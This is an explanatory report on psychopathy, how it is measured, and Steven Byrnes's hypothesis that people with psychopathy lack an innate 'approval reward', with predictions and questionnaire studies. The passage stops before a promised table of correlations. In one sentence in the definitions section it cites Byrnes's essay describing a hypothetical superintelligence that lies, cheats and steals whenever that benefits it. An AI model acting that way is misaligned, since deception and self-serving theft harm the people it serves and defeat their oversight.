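# Psychopathy and the enjoyment of social approval: a test of the approval-reward hypothesis

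## What psychopathy is and how it is measured

Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, manipulation, impulsivity and antisocial behaviour. Clinicians have long described it largely by what people with psychopathy lack, above all guilt and concern for others. In *Social drives 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that they also have little or no "approval reward", an innate signal that makes it pleasant to be thought well of by people one likes or admires. Most people may enjoy approval for its own sake. Whether psychopathy is what a person looks like without that enjoyment depends a good deal on how one defines psychopathy and "reward", and on who filled in which questionnaire.

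### The definition and its neighbours

The modern concept of psychopathy goes back to Hervey Cleckley, who wrote in the 1940s. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Cleckley sharply distinguished psychopaths from criminals, since a psychopath might never break the law. He identified psychopathy by emotional traits, which were a lack of remorse, little nervousness and an inability to love, all behind superficial charm and an outwardly normal manner. Robert Hare later based the standard clinical checklist on Cleckley's description, but he developed it with prisoners and gave crime more weight. Three of its items cover juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and the variety of a person's offences.

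Researchers still disagree about how much bad behaviour belongs in the definition. *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson, 2026) includes persistent antisocial behaviour alongside manipulation, callous disregard for others' rights, stimulation-seeking and poor control of anger. Others treat crime as a possible result of psychopathy and leave it out. This matters for any test of Byrnes's idea because, if the definition includes rule-breaking, a finding that people with psychopathy care little for rules is partly true by definition. There is more agreement that psychopathic traits run along a continuum, so "a psychopath" is someone who scores above a cutoff that researchers chose.

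The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has no separate diagnosis of psychopathy. The nearest diagnosis is antisocial personality disorder, which people often confuse with psychopathy. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role* (2025) lists the criteria for the disorder as disregard for others' rights, deceitfulness, impulsivity, irritability, irresponsibility and lack of remorse. Because these criteria mostly describe behavior, a reckless and hot-tempered offender can meet them without the grandiosity, charm and shallow feeling that clinicians look for in psychopathy. Chinchilla and colleagues use the conservative estimate that a third of people with the disorder are high in psychopathic traits, and add that a small minority of people with psychopathic traits do not meet the criteria for the disorder.

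"Sociopathy" is an informal term, not a diagnosis. *Traumatic brain injury, neurobiology of aggression and antisocial behavior* (2026) describes it as a term for chronic antisocial patterns that stem from a person's surroundings, such as severe neglect in childhood. Byrnes instead uses "sociopath" for roughly the person a clinician would call psychopathic, and in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) extends the word to a hypothetical artificial superintelligence that lies, cheats and steals whenever that benefits it.

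Narcissism and sadism are harder to separate from psychopathy, and both bear directly on what people with psychopathic traits enjoy. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, usually accompanied by a strong desire for admiration. It tends to be high in people with psychopathic traits, so Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014), in *Inverted Social Reward*, expected those traits to go with *more* enjoyment of admiration, the reverse of what Byrnes's hypothesis suggests. Sadism is the tendency to take pleasure in other people's suffering. Someone can in principle be callous without being sadistic, because they may be indifferent to suffering without enjoying it, but how clearly psychopathy and sadism separate in practice depends on the measure. Quinapanta-Castro, Suárez López and colleagues (2026), in *Psychopathy and Sadism*, report a pooled correlation of only .24 between the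 two, from studies that varied widely. In one sample from outside the justice system, however, the correlation was between .94 and .98 after the researchers corrected for measurement error, which means the questionnaires hardly distinguished the two traits.

### The interview and the questionnaires

Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) is the usual standard in prisons and forensic hospitals. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case files, and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a total of 0 to 40. The threshold for psychopathy is usually 30, equivalent to 15 items applying in full. Some researchers take 25 as a mark of high but "subclinical" psychopathy. Both thresholds are conventions, and studies can use others. Offenders in Europe score lower on average than those in North America, so the German brain-imaging study *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy*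 (2025) included anyone who scored 20 or more. A shorter screening version has 12 items and a clinical threshold of 18, and raters can score it without files.

Eighteen of the 20 checklist items fall into four groups, called facets, that recur throughout the research. *Validating a Four-Factor Model of Psychopathic Personality from the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure* (2025) describes all four. The interpersonal facet covers grandiosity, deceit and manipulation. The affective facet covers weak empathy, remorse and attachment. The lifestyle facet covers impulsive, parasitic and erratic living. The antisocial facet covers a low tolerance for frustration and a lasting disregard for social convention, which need not be criminal. The facets correlate, but a person can be high on one and ordinary on another, and people with different traits, such as a glib manipulator and an impulsive thief, may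 want quite different things.

Interviews are slow and case files are scarce outside prisons, so most studies of what people enjoy rely on self-report. The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale Short Form uses the same four facets as the PCL-R. In the version that Foulkes and colleagues used, people rate 28 statements, seven for each facet, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some versions have a 29th item, on the Antisocial facet. *Psychopathy facets and suicide risk among violently injured adults* (2026) gives "I don't feel bad about hurting people" as an example of an Affective item. One Interpersonal item is about having posed as someone else to get something. Asking people whether they are deceitful is an obvious weakness of self-report, though anonymous volunteers admit to more than one might expect.

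The triarchic model instead divides psychopathy into boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Boldness covers social confidence, fearlessness and calm under stress; meanness is callousness and exploitation; disinhibition is poor impulse control. The Triarchic Psychopathy Measure has 58 items, 19 each for boldness and meanness and 20 for disinhibition. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) explain in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* that the model leaves criminal behaviour out of the definition and includes some traits associated with good mental health. A high total score can therefore be due in large part to self-assurance, so it helps to check which of the three parts accounts for a result.

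For children and adolescents, researchers use the term callous-unemotional traits to describe low guilt, low empathy and little concern for others, a pattern that many regard as a forerunner of adult psychopathy. Parents or teachers often supply the ratings, which avoids self-flattery but limits the ratings to what adults can see. Young people can also rate themselves on scales such as the Youth Psychopathic Traits Inventory, which has Callous/Unemotional, Grandiose/Manipulative and Impulsive/Irresponsible factors. Foulkes and colleagues cite strong correlations between these three factors and the matching facets of the adult short form. Callous-unemotional scales cover little beyond the Affective side of psychopathy, so findings based on them may not apply to people who are charming and manipulative.

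### How common high scores are, and who takes part in the studies

A 2021 meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults and estimated a prevalence of 4.5% in the general population. Prevalence in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%. It was 1.2% when measured with the PCL-R or its shorter versions, and 5.4% with other instruments, mostly self-report. Among North American prisoners, 15.7% of men and 10.3% of women scored at least 30 on the PCL-R. The team's later Spanish study, which expressed several definitions of psychopathy in terms of a general personality test, estimated the prevalence of clinical psychopathy at about 0.55% and subclinical psychopathy at about 1.65%. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* (Nero, Dressel and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 1 to 5% for clinically significant traits.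 About 1% seems the best estimate for psychopathy as an interviewer would identify it. The higher estimates mostly reflect looser thresholds and samples of students and office staff.

An ordinary survey therefore contains very few people with psychopathy. Foulkes and colleagues recruited 505 adults for their main study through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. At a prevalence of 1.2%, about six of them would have met the clinical standard. Typical scores are also low. The 97 volunteers in *White Matter Correlates of Psychopathic Traits in a Japanese Community Sample* (2025) averaged 52 on the short form, or about 1.8 per item, so the average volunteer disagreed with nearly every item. Such a sample can show whether people who are somewhat more callous than others enjoy somewhat different things. Extending the result to a prisoner with a score of 32 requires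 assuming that the same trend continues at higher levels of psychopathy.

Findings from ordinary volunteers sometimes don't hold for people with high psychopathy scores. Nero and colleagues compared 427 controls with 288 adults above the 95th percentile on the triarchic measure, recruited mainly through a website about psychopathy. Older people reported less antisocial behaviour than younger people among the controls, but more in the high-scoring group. A study confined to ordinary volunteers would have found only the first pattern. Samples with few high scorers also have a narrow spread of scores, which tends to shrink correlations.

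Prison samples avoid that problem but have others. Offenders who are caught may differ from those who aren't, and imprisonment may itself change how a person thinks and feels. A questionnaire also doesn't work equally well in prison and outside it. In *Psychopathy in adult male offenders from Latin America* (2026), the answers of prisoners in Chile and Uruguay to the seven Affective items were not very consistent with one another, with a reliability of about .5, where 1 is perfect. Foulkes and colleagues found .76 among their online volunteers.

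Even extreme self-report scores cannot replace an interview. Nero's team interviewed 44 of their high scorers with the 12-item checklist. The high-scoring group's average on the questionnaire was above the 99th percentile, but those interviewed averaged 14.3 on the checklist, below the clinical threshold of 18. The two measures correlated at .49. Part of the gap comes from the checklist's greater emphasis on crime, but "people with psychopathy" can still refer to rather different people in different studies.

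### Reading a correlation

Most of the evidence consists of correlation coefficients (*r*), which range from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. A value of 0 means there is no linear relation, and a negative value means that one score tends to fall as the other rises. Variance is the spread of people's scores around the average, and the square of *r* is the share of the variance in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for.

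This report repeatedly uses three of the correlations that Foulkes and colleagues found. Each is between the total score on the short form and one subscale of the Social Reward Questionnaire, on which people rate how much they enjoy various kinds of social contact. The last column below shows where someone two standard deviations above the mean in psychopathic traits, roughly the top 2%, would fall on each subscale on average if the scores followed a bell curve and the relationship stayed linear that far out.

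| Enjoyment of | *r* with total psychopathic traits | Share of variance | Expected percentile of a very high scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | .05 | 0.25% | 54th |
| Kind and fair relationships | −.45 | about 20% | 18th |
| Cruelty and using others | .70 | 49% | 92nd |

The correlation in the first row, .05, is close to zero. With 505 people, sampling error alone gives it a margin of about .09 in either direction, so the true correlation could be slightly negative or as high as .14. The correlation in the third row is very large for personality research, where a single trait seldom accounts for half the variance in another.

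Correlations can mislead in both directions. Unreliable scales pull them towards zero, in the proportion

observed *r* ≈ true *r* × √(reliability of the first scale × reliability of the second).

The Antisocial facet had the lowest reliability in this sample, .61, and the Admiration subscale had .82. Even if the total score were as unreliable as that facet, correcting for unreliability would only raise the correlation from .05 to .07. Overlapping content, by contrast, inflates correlations. A person who agrees that hurting people feels fine has already partly said whether they enjoy cruelty, and some of the .70 correlation must come from that overlap. A correlation of any size also does not show what causes what. Callous people may learn to enjoy cruelty, people who enjoy cruelty may grow callous, or one temperament may produce both.

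### Three things that "reward" can mean

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning from which Byrnes takes the word, a reward is a number. A learner acts, receives the number, and adjusts so that actions that led to high numbers become more likely and actions that led to negative numbers become less likely. The learner need not feel anything. Byrnes thinks that the brain runs an algorithm of this kind, and that reward is a signal inside it. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the signal in its brain, not the cheese.

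Byrnes also separates innate drives from desires. Drives are circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that produce the reward signal, and desires are learned from that signal. A thought that was active just before a reward comes to seem good as an end in itself, and it loses its appeal if rewards stop following. For example, a surgeon's desire for colleagues' admiration may have developed from approval reward, or from years in which admiration brought referrals and money, and it could feel much the same to the surgeon either way.

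Psychologists usually use "reward" to mean something closer to experience. Every item of the Social Reward Questionnaire begins "I enjoy", so its scores measure reported pleasure and depend on people's honesty and self-knowledge. Byrnes tends to treat pleasure and positive reward as the same thing. If that is right, the questionnaire provides evidence about the reward signal, but only indirectly, because enjoyment of admiration could come from any drive that admiration has helped satisfy.

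Researchers also infer motives from behaviour. In a second study, Foulkes and colleagues measured how fast 110 people responded when they could win a pound sign or a Facebook "Like", and used speed as a measure of how much they valued each reward. Spantidaki Kyriazi, Bogaerts and colleagues (2024) studied the social motives that go with psychopathic traits in 125 volunteers, using questionnaires, a sharing task and recordings of facial muscle activity. Behaviour is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, but it does not show why a person makes the effort. Someone may respond quickly for a "Like" because they enjoy it, because it is useful to them, or because they enjoy winning.

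## The approval-reward hypothesis and its predictions about psychopathy

Byrnes tries to explain, in terms of brain circuits, why people make an effort for a smile, a compliment or a Facebook "Like". He divides the brain into two parts. The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, builds up a person's concepts and habits over a lifetime. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that come from the genes and contains the innate drives that produce reward. Byrnes thinks there are dozens of these drives.

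Social rewards pose a problem for this division. If Jun tells you that Xiu finds you cute, the news is pleasant at once, so something in the steering subsystem must have reacted to it. But the cortex stores "Xiu" and "cute" as learned patterns of activity, and genes cannot specify in advance which pattern will stand for what. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a "compassion / spite circuit" that could react without understanding the news. It would need only a rough signal that you are thinking about another person, a reading of how that person seems to feel, and two settings for whether the person is a friend and how much they matter.

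### How the circuit would work

Byrnes starts with crude detectors in the brainstem that respond to faces, voices and the human gait, much as other detectors respond to a scuttling spider. When one fires, it switches on a signal he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). Parts of the learning subsystem learn to predict this signal and can then switch it on themselves, so it also comes on when a person thinks of someone who isn't there.

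The signal briefly draws attention away from one's own bodily sensations, so any feeling the cortex represents in that moment is one it associates with the other person. The steering subsystem picks up how the other person seems to feel through its existing channel for pleasure and displeasure, which a lifetime of one's own feelings has tuned. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation", though he cautions that it may be only a learned association, for example between a colleague named Zoe and stress. The simulation carries only feelings, since the brainstem could not use the information that Zoe is looking at a saxophone.

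The reward then depends on a setting that runs from friend to enemy. If Zoe counts as a friend, her apparent pleasure produces a positive reward and her displeasure a negative one. If she counts as an enemy, the signs flip, so her misfortune is pleasant. Byrnes suggests that people come to count as friends partly because good things happen when they are around, but he attributes most of that calculation to other circuits that he has not worked out.

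Physiological arousal, the body's short-term activation, then scales the result up or down. A neighbour and a boss may both count as friends, but dealings with the boss feel more important, so arousal rises more and the boss's mood has more effect. Byrnes used to think that people want approval in proportion to how much they like or admire the person giving it, but he now thinks the desire depends on how high the stakes feel. For example, his nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about that of a four-year-old who idolised him.

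This circuit does not detect whether Zoe's feeling is *about* you, and Byrnes argues that it doesn't need to. The circuit fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face you or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is almost always thinking about you. If Zoe's pleasure brings a reward mainly when you have her attention, you learn to want Zoe to be pleased with you. The circuit that produces compassion therefore also produces a wish for admiration.

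All of this is conjecture, and nobody has identified the cell groups that would make up the circuit. Byrnes guesses that the friend-or-enemy setting consists of two groups of neurons in the medial hypothalamus that inhibit each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do, but says he does not know where they are. He is confident about the detectors and the learned predictors, less so about the empathetic simulation, and describes the circuit itself as speculative and "oversimplified at best". The animal evidence he cites is only suggestive. Rats will free a trapped rat if they feel friendly towards it, but Byrnes concedes that a simpler mechanism, such as a reward for hearing happy squeaks, could explain why rats help each other.

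### Four rewards from one circuit

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts the occasions when the circuit fires in someone by whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy, and whether that other person is thinking about them at the time.

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: their happiness is pleasant and their suffering unpleasant | Approval reward: it is pleasant when they feel good about me and unpleasant when they feel bad about me |
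| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering is pleasant and their happiness unpleasant | Provocation reward: it is pleasant to pick a fight with them |

These are names for groups of situations in which a single circuit fires, so someone whose circuit is weak should be weak in all four. Byrnes admits that he had no prior reason to expect a single circuit, and that "two or three or seven" could have served the same function. If enjoyment of approval and enjoyment of others' welfare vary independently, that would be evidence against a shared circuit, but an innate approval reward might still exist.

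Sympathy and approval are easy to confuse because they often motivate the same actions. Helping a friend relieves their distress and also earns their gratitude. Byrnes separates the two by what each would feel like alone. Sympathy reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, so ending it should return the helper to feeling normal. People tend to feel better than normal after helping, and he attributes the difference to approval reward. The two can also conflict. Sympathy alone would favour slipping an effective antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, but most people hold back because they think of what the friend would say.

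### How imagined approval leads to pride

Most AI systems that learn from reward receive it only after something happens in the outside world. Byrnes argues that people can get reward from a thought alone. Someone who realizes that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment feels good now, though nothing around them has changed.

Byrnes explains the mechanism with the example of a spider. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one behind the sofa. If only visible spiders were unpleasant, people would soon learn to avoid the unpleasantness by closing their eyes. He therefore proposes that the learned predictors feed into the reward system, so that the thought of a nearby spider produces a real negative reward and keeps producing it. In the same way, the thought of Zoe's approval would produce a real positive reward.

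Suppose that Tom, a new analyst, hands a report to Zoe, a senior colleague he admires. Zoe sees that he has checked every figure, looks up and smiles. Her glance raises Tom's arousal, his brain registers her pleasure, and because she counts as a friend, he gets a strong positive reward. The thoughts he was having just before it, about the figures and about Zoe reading them, now seem good in themselves. A week later, Tom is working alone on a report that Zoe will never see. He checks a figure and pictures, perhaps without noticing, how careful he would look to her, and the picture brings a faint version of the same reward. Byrnes calls this pride. He thinks most people may think about how they look to others as many as 10,000 times a day.

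Much of ordinary social life would follow from this. Tom will want credit for good work and dread blame for mistakes, which can make him more helpful but can also tempt him to hide an error. He will also want Zoe and people like her to think well of him in general, which is a desire for prestige, the status people freely give to those they admire. Some theorists treat prestige as the real goal behind all such behaviour. Byrnes thinks Tom finds Zoe's pleasure rewarding in itself and gains higher standing with her as a by-product, though he grants that the two views predict nearly the same actions.

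Tom will also pick up the norms of people who matter to him. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds because they care what the older teenagers think. On this view, even rebels usually conform to the norms of another group they admire. Punishing people who break norms is harder to explain, since someone who wants to look honest gains nothing by attacking a liar unless onlookers already take the attack as a sign of honesty. Byrnes answers that people first get angry for selfish reasons, at those who get in their way. Everyone then learns to read anger as a sign of what the angry person values, so anger at a liar can then win approval.

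Approval reward also affects which of their own desires people endorse. Someone whose friends admire walkers and laugh at readers will tend to see the urge to stay in with a book as a weakness, and the urge to go for a walk as part of who they really are. With friends of the opposite tastes, the same person would probably judge the two urges the opposite way. Approval reward supports long-term plans too. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), an essay that ties the belief that advanced AI will be hard to align with human intentions to the expectation that it will lack approval reward, Byrnes gives the example of someone saving for a car. He claims that the saver is usually enjoying the plan already, by telling friends about it or imagining their respect, rather than just giving up pleasure now for pleasure later.

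### Why the drive would be innate

An alternative explanation is that people learn to like approval because it leads to other rewards. Children who please adults get food, comfort and company, and might come to want the approval that precedes them. Byrnes's main reply relies on his view that a person does something either because it has regularly occurred within about a second of an innate reward, or as a deliberate step towards a goal they have in mind at the time. Compliments feel good at once, and people enjoying them are rarely thinking about the long-term benefits of a good reputation. So either the compliment itself triggers an innate reward, or something else that triggers one must follow almost immediately.

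Byrnes also notes that people in every culture seem to care about status, yet people who grew up in the same culture differ in how much they care. He would expect less difference between them if the wish for status were simply a useful habit that everyone has reason to learn. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because people also differ in what they have learned and in how much status has benefited them.

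The argument from evolution also has a consequence for psychopathy. A perfectly strategic person would not need an innate liking for approval, because they could seek it whenever it was useful, but people are not that strategic. Byrnes compares approval to pain. People who cannot feel pain know that injuries are bad for them, yet they are often careless about getting hurt. If approval works the same way, a person with no approval reward could understand the value of a good reputation and still neglect it.

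### Low arousal and the claim about psychopathy

Byrnes thinks that people with psychopathy feel approval reward and sympathy reward very weakly or not at all. His preferred explanation is chronically low physiological arousal. Because arousal multiplies everything the circuit produces, low arousal would weaken all four of its rewards. It does not multiply most other innate drives, so hunger, for example, would keep its normal strength. Low arousal would also make people bored and eager for thrills, which is how Byrnes explains the impulsive side of psychopathy.

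A toy formula shows how the multiplication works. Byrnes gives no equation, and the numbers here are invented.

reward = arousal × friendliness × the other person's apparent feeling

Arousal runs from 0 to 1, while the friendliness setting and apparent pleasure each run from −1 to 1. Suppose that when Zoe smiles at Tom, his arousal is 0.8, her friendliness setting is 0.5 and her apparent pleasure is 0.6. The reward is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. If imagined approval is a fifth as rewarding as real approval, the pride Tom feels when he checks a figure alone is worth about 0.05. If skipping the check saves effort worth 0.03, he checks the figure even though nobody will know. If his arousal were a tenth as high, the smile would be worth 0.024 and the pride about 0.005. Both are below 0.03, so he would skip the check when alone, and Zoe's smile by itself would not make him do it when she was there,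 though he might still do it if she controlled his bonus.

In this simple version, low arousal cuts sympathy and approval by the same proportion. Byrnes's 2024 account allows them to fall by different amounts. He describes a woman, Phoebe, who hardly reacts when she sees someone out of the corner of her eye or hears a distant voice, but who does react to eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when somebody is thinking about her, so she learns to want admiration much more than the happiness of others. Suppose the circuit fires only at an arousal of 0.2 or more, and that people at a distance normally produce 0.3 and eye contact 0.9. Halving a person's arousal gives 0.15 and 0.45. Approval reward falls by half, and sympathy reward for people at a distance disappears.

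In a footnote he marked as unchecked, Byrnes guessed that people with constitutionally low arousal would have a higher ratio of status drive to compassion. This is relevant because Foulkes and colleagues found that people with psychopathic traits enjoyed kindness much less than others did, but enjoyed admiration almost equally. The Phoebe mechanism could explain why enjoyment of kindness falls more, but it requires enjoyment of admiration to fall too, because halving 0.9 reduces it.

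The claim that low arousal doesn't dull hunger is also less secure than it looks. In 2024 Byrnes raised the possibility, which he called more elegant, that arousal makes *all* good things seem better and all bad things seem worse. If so, low arousal would dull the enjoyment of food and money as well as friendship, and psychopathy would be a general flatness with no special connection to other people. His later explanation of psychopathy depends on arousal having a narrower effect, but he offers no direct evidence for this.

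Low arousal is an old and disputed explanation of psychopathy. Macmillan's *53.2 Personality Disorders*, a textbook chapter, reports that antisocial, unemotional people show little bodily arousal while waiting for a shock or a loud noise. But in the 1977 review *Psychopathy and arousal*, critics argued that people with psychopathy vary more widely in arousal than others do, which uniformly low arousal would not explain.

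Byrnes limits the claim to some of the people diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder. He thinks people with this diagnosis fall into two groups, one with what is basically an anger disorder and one with low arousal, and he calls only the second group "sociopaths". Psychiatric Times (2026) makes a similar distinction between kinds of aggression, linking planned aggression to low arousal and reactive aggression to anger and a highly activated nervous system.

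The limit is reasonable, but it could make the hypothesis impossible to refute. When someone with little guilt or concern for others described being very sensitive to people's opinions, Byrnes took the sensitivity as one reason to rule out the low-arousal kind of psychopathy. If caring about approval rules out psychopathy, then psychopaths will lack approval reward by definition. A fair test has to select people by another feature, such as their scores on the affective facet, before measuring what they enjoy.

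### The pity play

Byrnes's favourite behavioural evidence comes from the clinical psychologist Martha Stout, whose book *The Sociopath Next Door* tells readers how to recognise people without a conscience. In a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *The Sociopath Next Door Quotes*, Stout writes that "the best clue is, of all things, the pity play". She considers this appeal for sympathy a more reliable sign than any threat or sinister mannerism. In a magazine interview with Simon, also titled *The Sociopath Next Door*, she said that pity is useful to a manipulator because people will do almost anything for someone they feel sorry for.

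Pity brings help, but it also means that others see you as weak or unlucky. Most people find that at least a little humiliating, and approval reward would explain why. Byrnes argues that a person without approval reward doesn't feel this humiliation, so the pity play is an effective strategy with no drawbacks. Stout's general picture fits this. She told Simon that most people are mainly concerned with what others think of them, especially those close to them, and that "the sociopath is generally not concerned with that at all".

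This is fairly weak evidence. Stout relies on what people told her about those who had hurt them, with no comparison group of ordinary liars or ordinary people in trouble. She also defines sociopathy broadly, counting one American in 25 as a sociopath, about four times the share that a clinical interview would probably identify. Her practical rule in BookBrowse's *An interview with Martha Stout* is narrower than the phrase "pity play" suggests. It concerns someone who both consistently hurts people and campaigns for their sympathy, and the hurting may account for most of the rule's diagnostic value.

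A person who loves admiration but feels no guilt could also beg for pity, if the money or the second chance mattered more to them than losing face. The pity play would support Byrnes only if it were common even where boasting or charm would work equally well. Stout does not compare these tactics, and she also describes sociopaths as exceptionally charming.

### Dominance and prestige

People with psychopathic traits often seem to want status very much, which seems to conflict with the theory that they don't care what others think. Byrnes answers by distinguishing prestige from dominance. He attributes prestige-seeking to approval reward and expects it to be very weak in the low-arousal kind of psychopathy, except where prestige is a means to something else. He attributes the pursuit of dominance, the status people grant out of fear, to a separate "drive to feel feared". This drive would make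 other people's submission pleasant, and evolution might favour it because a dominant animal gets food and mates without having to fight. Byrnes says the drive may be strong in some people with psychopathy and weak in others, and that he has not thought about it much.

The split does not fully resolve the difficulty. In Byrnes's 2024 sketch, the drive to feel feared works in parallel with the compassion / spite circuit. It responds to the other person's apparent fear rather than their pleasure, but like that circuit, it combines this signal with the observer's own arousal. Low arousal should therefore weaken the enjoyment of dominance too. To explain why a low-arousal person would strongly enjoy dominance, Byrnes would have to drop the role of arousal in this drive or suppose that the drive starts out unusually strong. His view is therefore compatible with Stout's sociopaths, who live "only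 to dominate others and win", but he has not shown that it predicts them.

### What the hypothesis predicts

Eight predictions follow from Byrnes's account, some more firmly than others, though he does not list them himself. He tends to think of differences in drives as differences of degree rather than defects. If he is right, the predictions should also hold, in a milder form, for ordinary volunteers with somewhat raised psychopathic traits.

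1. Admiration should be less enjoyable. This is the central prediction. It applies most clearly to admiration from people who matter to the person and who have nothing else to offer, because admiration that regularly brings money or sex could become pleasant by association. If people with strong psychopathic traits enjoy even useless admiration as much as anyone, the hypothesis is in serious trouble.

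2. Kind and fair relationships should be less enjoyable. Weak sympathy reward predicts this, and so does weak approval reward, since Byrnes traces much of the pleasure of helping to approval. But almost any theory of psychopathy predicts it, so confirming it says little about approval in particular.

3. An enemy's suffering should bring little pleasure. This goes against the popular image of the psychopath, and it follows directly if arousal multiplies all four rewards. Byrnes has suggested elsewhere that people with psychopathy are cruel partly to relieve boredom. That could account for a good deal of enjoyable cruelty, but it should be cruelty for excitement, towards whoever is at hand, and it should fade when something more exciting is available.

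4. Dominance may be very enjoyable. The hypothesis permits this without requiring it, so a strong taste for power would not count for much in its favour. A weak one would not count against it either.

5. Rewards that have nothing to do with other people, such as food and comfort, should have their normal appeal. A general loss of pleasure would instead favour the idea that arousal amplifies everything.

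6. Arousal should be low, and specifically the quick rise in arousal when another person makes eye contact or starts to speak. A low resting heart rate is only indirect evidence, because in Byrnes's circuit it is the momentary jump that does the multiplying. The jump can come and go within half a second. Pupil size follows it fairly closely, and skin conductance more slowly.

7. Prestige should matter only as a means. People with psychopathy should lose interest in a good reputation once it stops paying, and when they do pursue one they should have the payoff in mind. If the comparison with pain holds, they should also pursue it patchily, and sometimes damage a reputation that they would have done better to protect.

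8. Pride and embarrassment should be faint, since both depend on imagining how one looks to others. A person who feels little of either should behave much worse when certain that nobody will find out. They should also have less reason to look away or cover their face after a blunder, which Byrnes tentatively explains as a way of damping down the arousal that makes disapproval hurt. He adds that some people with psychopathy seem to lack a stable sense of who they are, as one might expect if most people build their self-image out of what others would admire.

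## What people with psychopathic traits report enjoying

Byrnes's central prediction is that people with psychopathic traits enjoy admiration less than other people do. The simplest test is to ask them, which researchers have done with the Social Reward Questionnaire (SRQ). In the adult samples, people with stronger psychopathic traits report enjoying cruelty much more and kindness less, but admiration about as much as other people do. The best evidence for Byrnes's prediction comes from two samples of young people, in which those with more callous traits report enjoying admiration slightly less.

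### How researchers built the questionnaire

Foulkes, Viding and colleagues (2014), in *Social Reward Questionnaire (SRQ)*, wanted to measure pleasure separately from goals. Someone can make a point of being fair without enjoying it, so existing questionnaires on social goals could not measure what people enjoy. They reviewed earlier theories and scales and listed 19 possible kinds of social reward, including being admired, being popular, helping others, leading, dominating and being cruel. They then wrote 123 "I enjoy" statements.

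Eight psychology researchers scored each statement for how well it represented its kind of reward, and the team kept the best 75. The team dropped one kind of reward, seeking thrills with other people, because the panel found it unclear. The finished questionnaire therefore has no measure of shared excitement to compare with enjoyment of cruelty, which would have helped test Byrnes's idea that people with psychopathy are cruel partly to relieve boredom.

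Next, 305 adults on Mechanical Turk rated the 75 statements for 40 cents each. The team used exploratory factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, and found nine groups. They discarded three that were too weak or too narrow. They also removed 22 statements that fitted no group clearly or fitted more than one, and kept the best 23 of the rest. Some of the original kinds, such as dominance and leadership, have no subscale of their own. When another 505 people filled in the short version, the six remaining groups fitted their answers well.

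| Subscale | Items | Sample item | Average score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | 4 | "I enjoy achieving recognition from others" | 5.09 |
| Prosocial Interactions | 5 | "I enjoy treating others fairly" | 5.98 |
| Negative Social Potency | 5 | "I enjoy embarrassing others" | 2.04 |
| Passivity | 3 | "I enjoy following someone else's rules" | 3.13 |
| Sexual Relationships | 3 | "I enjoy having an active sex life" | 5.06 |
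| Sociability | 3 | "I enjoy going to parties" | 4.61 |

The Admiration subscale seems to measure enjoyment of being admired. It correlated at .42 with a short measure of narcissism, so a near-zero correlation with psychopathic traits is unlikely to mean that the subscale measures nothing. However, it is the least stable of the six subscales. When 45 people retook the SRQ about 12 days later, their two Admiration scores correlated at .69, compared with .88 for Negative Social Potency.

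Two gaps in the SRQ matter more for testing Byrnes's prediction, which is mainly about approval from people someone looks up to. First, respondents are told to think of everyone in their lives, from partners to people they have just met, so a score mixes enjoyment of that approval with enjoyment of flattery from strangers. Second, every item is about enjoyment, so the SRQ does not measure how much disapproval hurts, which is the other half of approval reward.

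### Four samples

Foulkes and colleagues gave the SRQ and the short psychopathy scale to 505 adults online, nine in ten of them in the United States, with an average age of 34. These are almost certainly the same 505 people as in the SRQ's validation study, since the ages, sexes and ethnic groups match exactly. In the validation study, a different psychopathy scale with four items correlated at .59 with enjoyment of cruelty, −.41 with enjoyment of kindness and −.04 with enjoyment of admiration. The results therefore do not depend on one psychopathy questionnaire, but the validation study isn't an independent replication.

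For their second study, Foulkes and colleagues tested 110 men in person at University College London, mostly students, with an average age of 22. *Scenario-specific aberrations of social reward processing in dimensional schizotypy and psychopathy* (Aldridge-Waddon, Vanova and colleagues, 2022) compared psychopathy with schizotypy, a set of traits such as odd beliefs and social withdrawal that resemble a mild form of schizophrenia. Its 154 participants were mostly students, and three quarters were women. About half came to a laboratory and the rest answered online.

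The fourth sample is younger. In *Social Reward Questionnaire—Adolescent Version and its association with callous–unemotional traits*, Foulkes, Neumann and colleagues (2017) surveyed 568 pupils aged 11 to 16 at two London state schools during morning registration. They removed the questionnaire's items about sex and simplified two others, for example changing "achieving recognition from others" to "getting praise from others". The schools allowed little time, so the study used only a six-item scale to measure callous-unemotional traits, with statements such as "You feel bad or guilty when you do something wrong", scored in reverse.

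The table gives all the correlations. Where a cell has three figures, they are for the 505 online adults, the 110 men and the Aldridge-Waddon sample, in that order. If the true correlation were zero, the observed correlation would usually fall within .09 of zero for the online adults, .19 for the men, .16 for the Aldridge-Waddon sample and about .08 for the pupils.

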